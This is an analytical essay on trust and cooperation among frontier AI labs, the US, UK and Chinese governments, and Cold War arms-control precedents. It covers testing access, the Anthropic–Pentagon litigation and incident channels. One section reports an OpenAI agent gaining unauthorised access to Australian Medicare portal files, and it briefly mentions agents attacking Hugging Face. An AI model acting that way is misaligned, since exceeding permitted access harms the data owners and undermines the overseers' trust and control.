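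Sinofsky's objection overlooks that a sincere lab could refuse to stop entirely while its rivals continue, because it might lose its influence over how they build AI. But Anthropic's delays show that partial restraint was possible without an agreement, which weakens any claim that the labs had no choice. The share sale fits both accounts, since a company might talk about danger to make its products sound powerful, but a prospectus also has to warn investors that safety work could cost them money. Altman's announcement that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do, looks more like a sacrifice, though a company may have several reasons to postpone a listing.

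Motives can also be mixed, so it is more useful to ask what a lab would do when safety and profit conflict. Lobbying is good evidence of this because companies do much of it out of public view. Amodei argued in November that states should be free to go further than federal law. Yet according to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, and that leaked in October, would have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation. Two days after the first report, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would update that language. The New York legislator Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Forecasts should give very little weight to a lab's public praise for audits if the lab fights them in private.

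Removing an obstacle that a lab has named would also help to test its sincerity. If the US government gave the labs permission to agree on a speed limit, a lab that wanted coordination should propose dates and accept inspection, while one that only wanted an excuse would probably name another obstacle. David Sacks, a former Trump official, set a cruder test in September when he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for government. Anthropic's delay partly meets it. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence because its own accidents prompted them.

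The most revealing evidence would be a lab holding back while it is behind, or matching a rival's delay when it could have overtaken the rival. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by January. If a competitor takes a clear lead before then and Anthropic still waits, its restraint doesn't depend on being ahead. If Anthropic starts training on time, outsiders will need METR to tell them whether it finished the work.

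## Comparing trust and cooperation between labs and governments

METR can report on Anthropic's security work only because Anthropic gave METR's staff access, and government testers have mostly depended on labs' permission too. Since 2023, labs have shown behavioural trust by letting British and American institutes test some models before release. Labs must decide whether to give access for each new model, so an observer can compare the access they gave with what labs and governments were saying about each other at the time.

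### What the labs promised and delivered

In 2023 leading labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, pledged to let the UK's new AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute) test their models. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024. OpenAI had shared models already on the market, but it was unclear whether AISI had tested any of them before launch, so a careful comparison at the time would have recorded OpenAI's pre-release access as unknown.

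In April 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". He was talking about practical obstacles rather than doubting the institute's good faith, and Anthropic had delivered on testing by June. A forecaster who relied on the tone of his remark might have wrongly predicted that the company wouldn't cooperate.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed similar agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, covering models before and after release. Altman publicly backed "pre-release testing" by the American institute that month, while OpenAI's record in Britain was still unclear. The full agreements are not public. Haven points out that the press release neither defined a bad test result nor set consequences for ignoring one. A lab could therefore fully comply with its agreement and still release a model that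 the testers considered dangerous.

The American institute was about a year old, so the labs had little record to base their trust on. They may have trusted such bodies in a generalised way, as Rathbun describes, or seen an advantage in helping to shape the tests. Britain's newly elected government was also promising "binding regulation" for the companies with the most powerful models, so the labs were granting even voluntary access under some legal threat.

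Access continued, but its extent is hard to measure. Technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, some before release and some after (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same early access that Google DeepMind gave for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Calculating a compliance rate from his figure would also require knowing how many models the labs released.

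### The June 2026 review order

The Trump administration publicly championed deregulation, but it kept the testing programme and renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says CAISI focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had also submitted models.

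Testing therefore continued despite a change of president and of official attitude. If it had depended on trust between lab chiefs and the White House, it would probably have at least been interrupted. Trust between technical staff may have lasted through the change, or the labs may have found the tests useful under both administrations.

Trump then ordered a more formal review. A draft in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House abruptly postponed the signing after inviting AI executives to attend (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Trump signed a revised version on 2 June.

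The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up the following process:

1. Government agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
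4. The government and the developer choose together which partners get early access.

The order sets no minimum period, so a developer that offered one day would still be taking part. It also bars the use of this process to create a compulsory licence. But the legal publisher Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that participation may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses could damage its reputation and attract scrutiny on national security grounds. A lab may therefore take part without trusting the government.

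Trump had told the agencies to work with AI developers on the design of this framework for testing AI models, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details just before the White House briefed companies on 4 August (Semafor, *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among those at the briefing (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The administration said it had met its deadline but would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Only companies in the process would receive details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains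 hidden*, 2026).

Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some secrecy is reasonable, since published tests of hacking ability could help attackers or let a developer train its model to pass. But the White House could have published the participants' names and how many days of access each gave without revealing any test. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the order increased access or only renamed the access that already existed.

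### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most open conflict between a lab and a government in 2026 was about how the US military could use Claude. The Pentagon began using it in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in September 2025 insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* takes this account from the company's own court petition, but Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) describes the same two disputed restrictions.

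In February 2026 Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. In March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk twice, under different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), one "Determination" was dated 3 March but did not reach the company until 19 March.

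On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's wider ban. But on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reported. Under the two rulings, Anthropic could still work with other agencies, but defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon (MeriTalk).

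In August Lin ruled that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, finding that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a repost of ABC News). Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, responded that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). On 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation before it by two votes to one, a result that Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for Trump.

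The majority in Washington had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor openly and honestly enforcing its restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law covers.

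This dispute clearly shows why a claim about trust should specify what the party is trusted to do. The more reliably Anthropic enforces its two limits, the less the Pentagon can rely on it for unrestricted use. The dispute is therefore mildly encouraging evidence that the company keeps its promises. Anthropic kept the limits despite the harm to itself, which the Washington judges independently recognized in April when they accepted that it would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). It may also have gained admirers among customers and recruits.

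The two sides' interests diverged before their trust in each other visibly declined. The Pentagon demanded new terms, neither side would give way, and about five months after the demand Trump and Hegseth publicly attacked the company. A survey of mutual trust in the summer of 2025 might have found no problem.

### Conflict with one agency, cooperation with others

Anthropic continued to give testers early access to its models in 2026, which suggests that open hostility does not reduce a lab's cooperation with government generally. In June a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). According to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the US government also reviewed Mythos 5 before Anthropic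 offered it to selected American organisations. Anthropic attended the August briefing on the review framework and signed the White House Accord on 29 September, four days after losing in court.

Anthropic kept cooperating even after the government restricted its business. In June the administration blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. One member of the Lords complained that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. The models' capabilities seem to have mattered more than the government's quarrel with the company, because a few weeks later officials also intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* attributes both interventions to fears about cyberattacks.

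The conflict may still have affected cooperation. Anthropic might have given testers more time or information if relations had been better, though outsiders cannot check this. The conflict could also have increased its cooperation elsewhere, because a company that has lost its defence contracts has more reason to please the agencies that still buy from it.

The NSA, whose director decides which models the review order covers, is part of the Pentagon. To take part in the review, Anthropic therefore has to deal with the same department that considers it a security risk.

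### How Britain lost early access

AISI had good relations with Anthropic but still lost early access to one of its models. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it did not give AISI the model, saying it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing.

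Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

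AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had meanwhile written to a parliamentary committee that the institute's "trusted relationships" still let it test a range of important models. He noted that it had examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). He also described AISI as in "daily conversation" with companies including Anthropic, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. De Zoete had reason to be diplomatic because his institute depends on the labs' goodwill. But if he was sincere, the institute's access fell because a third party with more power over the labs intervened, while trust stayed the same.

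It is unclear how much access AISI lost. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* argued that withholding one model might be a single decision, and that Anthropic's next frontier launch would show whether it was. That launch, Claude Opus 5.5, came on 22 September, and the White House's request reportedly covered it. This looks more like a policy, but if the policy is that Americans test first, AISI's access could be delayed rather than refused. AISI's early look at Astra would be consistent with this if American testers had finished by then.

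The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. A British law might not have been enough, because the labs are American and would have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

### The calls for a regulator

Over five weeks in the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. All three wanted outsiders to test models before the public could use them, and a single body that could limit access to dangerous ones. They disagreed about how much power the US government should have:

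- Amodei proposed a federal agency able to block a release from its first day, like the Federal Aviation Administration.
- Hassabis proposed a body that the industry would pay for and the government would oversee, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Its reviews would start as voluntary and could become a condition of selling a model.
- Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and use access to models and markets to make them comply.

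Amodei asked for the strongest federal power while his company was suing the federal government. Self-interest explains this request about as well as trust does. A company that has had less than 90 minutes' notice of a restriction may prefer an agency with published rules, even a strict one. Smaller competitors would also find certification harder to afford, so critics quoted in The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* warn that the rules could entrench the largest labs. The rivals gave up nothing by praising Hassabis's plan, so their praise is weak evidence of how they would treat a real regulator.

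### Friendly relations and weak promises

Trump's public answer in September was hostile. Axios reported that he said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also called worldwide regulation a "globalist scheme" and claims about AI risk a "hoax". These statements did not match the government's actions, as it had already restricted two companies' models that summer. Axios also reported that officials privately admitted a completely hands-off approach was untenable.

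He was milder once the labs came to the White House. The Accord of 29 September says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83* notes. In the newsletter's assessment, the Accord's promises go little further than what the companies were already doing.

The wording is also weak. A former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States observes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls (Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*). They use "will" only when agreeing to meet regularly. By law, the committee's own agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce.

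The friendliest episode of the year produced some of the weakest commitments, while the restrictions that actually bound a lab came without any goodwill. The undemanding terms may have produced the goodwill, because companies find it easy to be friendly towards a government that asks little of them. The pattern therefore does not show that goodwill makes commitments weak.

The Accord's defenders think it may be stronger than it looks. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, could punish labs that break public promises. But that possibility gives companies a reason to promise less, because a lawyer who expects the FTC to enforce each sentence will prefer "believe" and "should" to "will".

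On 30 September, the day after the signing of the Accord, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry had already been under way for weeks, so the FTC was investigating the companies while another part of the government was inviting them to the signing. The inquiry therefore doesn't show that trust collapsed after the Accord. No lab has publicly changed its conduct because of the inquiry, although lawyers may already be advising companies to keep better safety records.

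### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

Testing agreements show what a lab will share with a government when it has time to prepare. Whether a lab reports an accident is a harder test of cooperation, because the lab may be the only party that knows about it.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public on 23 September, and OpenAI apologised in October.

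OpenAI took at least a month, and possibly almost three, to discover what its agent had done. This is a problem of competence, which better monitoring might solve. OpenAI then waited between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August it found out, before telling the government whose files were involved. It may have spent some of that time establishing what happened, but a government doesn't need a finished investigation to start checking its own systems. This second delay, unlike the first, bears on whether governments can rely on OpenAI to disclose bad news.

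OpenAI had promised in 2023 to share information about risks with governments but set no deadline, so a lenient scorer could mark the promise kept where a strict one would count any unnecessary delay as breaking it. The notice on 10 September is better evidence of good faith than the October apology, because OpenAI gave it before the public knew. But the company was already under scrutiny for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and may have expected the Australian breach to come out anyway.

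Any loss of Australian trust would have come after the failure, so it could not have caused the failure. It is less clear whether the breach reduced cooperation. Reports from the week of Albanese's announcement, such as CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, mention no cancelled contract or new condition on OpenAI's work in Australia. An angry speech would be weaker evidence of reduced cooperation than a contract that the government didn't renew, a requirement to report incidents within a fixed number of hours, or a new right to inspect OpenAI's logs.

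The Australian disclosure came a day before Politico's report about Britain, but it can't explain how Anthropic's change toward AISI began, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI three weeks earlier.

### Why "the government" and "the lab" are poor units

If Anthropic's staff had been surveyed in September 2026 on how much they trusted "the US government", they would have been rating several organisations at once. The Pentagon had banned the company from its contracts, CAISI had been testing its models, and the FTC was investigating it. The National Cyber Director's office was asking it for favours, and two courts had reached opposite conclusions about it. A single trust score averaged across these organisations would not predict how Anthropic would behave towards any one of them.

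Responsibility also moves between agencies. Labs signed their testing agreements with CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. But the June order puts the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of the new review, with Commerce among the officials they consult. According to BGR, the May draft didn't give the commerce secretary even that role. A lab may trust CAISI's scientists after working with them for two years, but may not have worked with the people now making the decisions.

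The same official can also be involved in both a dispute with a lab and cooperation with it. Michael, the official who insisted that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, became one of four leaders of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force in October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is another. The task force is supposed to consult the AI companies for a report on risks and opportunities, so Anthropic will have to cooperate with an official whose department it is suing.

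Labs are no more uniform than governments. Altman can praise government testing while a product team resists giving testers two more weeks. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October may have been more willing than their managers to talk to outside evaluators. A forecaster should find out who controls the action being forecast. For early access, this may be a little-known head of security or lawyer.

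Even after the right people are identified, factors other than trust can explain whether a lab cooperates. An agency can offer contracts, open an investigation or restrict who may buy a model, and any of these can lead a lab to cooperate with an agency it distrusts. Private lawsuits can discourage cooperation. One accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking competition law by agreeing to slow down, which gives the companies a reason to avoid joint safety work even with people they trust.

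For a time, the clearest measure of trust was whether labs gave Britain's AISI access to their models, because no British law required it and Britain had little power to punish a refusal. Now that Washington wants to test the models first, a lab that withholds one from AISI may only be obeying its own government.

The Pentagon case may soon allow a better comparison. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear it, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the court still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. If it refuses, Anthropic will have a new grievance against the Pentagon but much the same reasons to cooperate with CAISI. If Anthropic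 then gave CAISI less time with its next model than with its last, that would suggest its distrust had spread from the Pentagon to CAISI.

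## Comparing trust and cooperation between the United States and China

Unlike Anthropic, which could take the Pentagon to court, the United States and China have no court that could make them keep an agreement about AI. Each government would have to rely on inspections, the other's interests, or trust. Their AI agreements are too recent to show which of these matters most, so this section starts with Cold War agreements that have had time to succeed or fail.

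### Three Cold War agreements

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then built a huge secret weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992, under Boris Yeltsin.

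Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were fairly good in 1972, but that goodwill did not prevent the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had not needed to trust the Soviets much, because President Richard Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969 without asking for anything in return. His advisers thought the weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were lying about having given them up. His account is a convenient excuse, but if it is true, mistrust helped cause the breach.

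The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors visited the other side's bases at short notice and kept a permanent watch outside one missile factory in each country. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. The alleged breach came after the inspections ended, but that does not prove that ending them caused it.

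Kydd argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev won Western trust through costly signals, such as agreeing by treaty to give up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans and to let in foreign inspectors. In this account, trust grew with the treaty and then made later agreements easier. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth are more sceptical of such explanations, and argued in 2000 that retreat served Moscow's interests because the Soviet economy could no longer support the rivalry with the West.

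Soviet economic decline explains why Gorbachev offered concessions better than it explains why Ronald Reagan, who had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", came to think they were sincere. A sceptic can reply that Reagan didn't need to think they were sincere, because inspectors could check Soviet compliance. The INF Treaty alone can't settle whether cooperation depended on trust.

In *Anatomy of Mistrust* (1997), Larson examined agreements that were never reached, which a study of signed treaties alone would leave out. She argued that American leaders missed a chance to ease the Cold War after Stalin died in 1953 because they dismissed Soviet gestures as tricks. She thought it takes several conciliatory acts, such as the Soviet withdrawal from Austria in 1955, to change a distrustful opponent's mind. Nobody can know, however, whether the Soviets would have kept a deal made in 1953.

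The hotline between Washington and Moscow needed very little trust because it was a teleprinter link with nothing to inspect. The two governments set it up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which urgent messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. Both sides used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. In 1971 they also promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, which clarified what kind of event required a message.

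A forecaster who relied on how friendly the two governments were at the time would have expected the Biological Weapons Convention to do better than the hotline. Whether compliance could be verified and how tempting it was to cheat would have been better predictors. Three famous cases can't show how often that is true, but they show that a government can secretly break an agreement it signed on friendly terms and that enemies can keep a useful one.

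### What the two governments have agreed about AI

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) states that they also agreed not to integrate AI into nuclear command and control. The White House's account of the meeting was narrower. It affirmed human control over the decision and called for prudence in military AI. Those terms would still allow AI to analyse warnings of an attack for a human commander.

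The United States had already adopted a similar policy in 2022, so keeping to the statement required little of Washington. The statement had no verification, so outsiders can't see whether either military has kept to it, and compliance should be scored as "unknown". The statement also did not lead quickly to anything else. After officials held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, more than two years passed without another official AI dialogue, as Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

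Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. In early September, officials were preparing for AI talks in the middle of the month (Chen, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, 2026). The two sides then discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Xi visited Washington later that week, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed.

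Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list of eight outcomes. The seventh establishes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet described the same two steps but called them the "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for SI incidents (CNA, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*; Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

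CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). The difference is harmless for now because Trump uses the term as a synonym for AI. But if a later administration took it to mean only systems that outperform people at nearly everything, the American text might not cover a break-in by an ordinary AI agent.

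A more serious problem is that neither text defines an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. The 1971 nuclear agreement, by contrast, specified which nuclear incidents it covered.

Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went a little further on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to keep human judgement in command of the technology. He also said that they should have no illusions about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A scorer should give no credit for this yet, because it is an expectation rather than an agreement.

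Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum. The public accounts of what they decided about AI differ:

- Bessent said that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).
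- Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no content or date (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).
- Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cites Xinhua.

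Xi's words fit both American versions but confirm neither a military rule nor a plan for guardrails. It is also unclear whether this conversation was the November exchange that both governments had promised. As of early December, a scorer could mark the presidents' meeting as having happened, the incident channel as agreed but not shown to work, and the guardrails as too vague to score.

Trump's remark is still a change from September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested before the summit that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk. If so, the talks depend at least as much on Trump's view of American technology as on his view of Xi.

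### What each side says about the other

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that while the two of them ran their countries, "we are never going to have a problem" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). On the same day, a new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). A survey of Trump's trust in Xi would not have predicted this action by his Commerce Department. His confidence also depends on both men being in power, and Trump leaves office in January 2029.

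Other American statements are much less warm. In June, Bessent said the "biggest risk" for the United States in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Five months later, he presented an AI agreement with China as a major achievement. The two statements are consistent if he sees the agreement as a way to make the race less dangerous without slowing it.

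Two surveys of mostly American experts provide broader evidence. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, received answers from 79 former US officials and China experts in December 2025. In one question, CSIS asked whether each country would keep the commitments it made when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that autumn. These commitments covered tariffs, soybeans and export controls, not AI safety.

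*Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) found that just over half of respondents expected both countries to keep some commitments and fall short on others, while 34 per cent thought neither was likely to keep its commitments. Another 13 per cent expected only the United States to keep its commitments, and nobody expected only China to. The report says that 3 per cent, or one respondent, expected both countries to keep all their commitments. One person out of 79 is about 1 per cent, so either two people chose that answer or fewer than half of the 79 answered the question. If fewer than half answered, the 13 per cent would be only four or five people.

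This question is useful because it asks about particular promises, so the results can begin to test people's answers. By November 2026 China was on track to meet that year's soybean pledge but had delivered only a fraction of other promised farm purchases. That looks like what the majority predicted, at least on the Chinese side. But people could have made the same prediction from the last trade deal, under which China bought only 58 per cent of what it had promised.

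The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another American think tank, collected 362 responses between April and June 2026, mainly from its own members. It asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how coherent AI governance would be in 2035, with full coherence meaning that all major countries followed common, enforceable rules. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report that more than 80 per cent of answers were below the midpoint and the average was 32. Respondents also thought that an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding multilateral one.

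The slider measures pessimism, which may not come from distrust. A respondent could trust both governments and still expect common rules to fail because of legislatures, companies or the pace of technology. Among respondents who gave a location, 84 per cent were in North America and 3 per cent in East Asia and the Pacific, so neither survey provides much evidence about Chinese opinion.

The clearest public account of distrust between the United States and China over AI comes from Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes a "trust deficit" in which American officials increasingly see China's AI as a strategic threat, while many in China believe that the United States uses security arguments to hide a plan to contain their country. Xiao argues that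 the two governments recognise many of the same dangers, but each doubts that the other would act with restraint.

Xiao also thinks Western officials tend to expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, whereas Chinese diplomats more often treat trust as a condition for cooperation. If this is right, an American offer of inspections to build trust could sound to Chinese officials like a demand for access that only trusted partners should have. This is one scholar's generalisation, however, and the hotline and INF Treaty show that communist governments can accept cooperation before trust is established.

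Chinese official statements range from cordial to angry depending on the subject. A foreign ministry spokesman called the new dialogue an "important pathway" for making AI benefit everyone (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In June, the party's newspaper had accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry (People's Daily Online's *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility*, 2026). Chinese commentators said that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). American officials gave nearly the opposite reason, attributing the talks to the US lead, so each side offered an explanation favorable to itself.

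Xiao's articles deserve somewhat more weight because they include a criticism of Beijing that a writer aiming only to defend the government would probably have omitted. In September Xiao wrote that China had not publicly set out an agenda for the dialogue and had left the United States to shape it.

### How much trust each step needs

The steps under discussion differ in how much a government loses if its rival exploits it, which is P − S in the threshold formula for an assurance game. Suppose that for every step, a government gains 1 unit more by cooperating with a cooperative rival than by cheating it (R − T = 1). The losses below are invented, but their order is reasonable.

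| Step | What happens if the other side exploits it | P − S | Trust threshold | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | Officials waste some time | 0.1 | 9% | Under way |
| Warning of incidents | The rival learns of a failure and can use or publicise it | 0.5 | 33% | Agreed, with no published terms |
| Sharing test methods | The rival improves its models or learns secrets | 1 | 50% | Bessent expects some exchange |
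| Joint limits | The rival secretly continues and takes the lead | 4 | 80% | Trump has mentioned guardrails without details |

Two governments will talk whether they each see a 10 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of cooperation, so talks barely help an observer distinguish between the two cases. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that both governments trust each other enough for joint limits. If governments with that much trust hold talks 95 per cent of the time and others do so 80 per cent of the time, news of talks should raise her estimate only to 0.19 / 0.83, or 23 per cent. A refusal to talk would be more informative, lowering her estimate to 6 per cent.

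Warnings need more trust than talks do because the recipient has to believe them. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would say it was an accident whether or not it had ordered the attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government could reassure the other in that case. A message would be more convincing if it came with technical logs or if the sender visibly shut the system down.

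A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government can also only report what its labs tell it, and they may take weeks to do so, as in the case of OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal. The first serious test will be whether one side promptly uses the channel to report an embarrassing failure that the other has not yet discovered.

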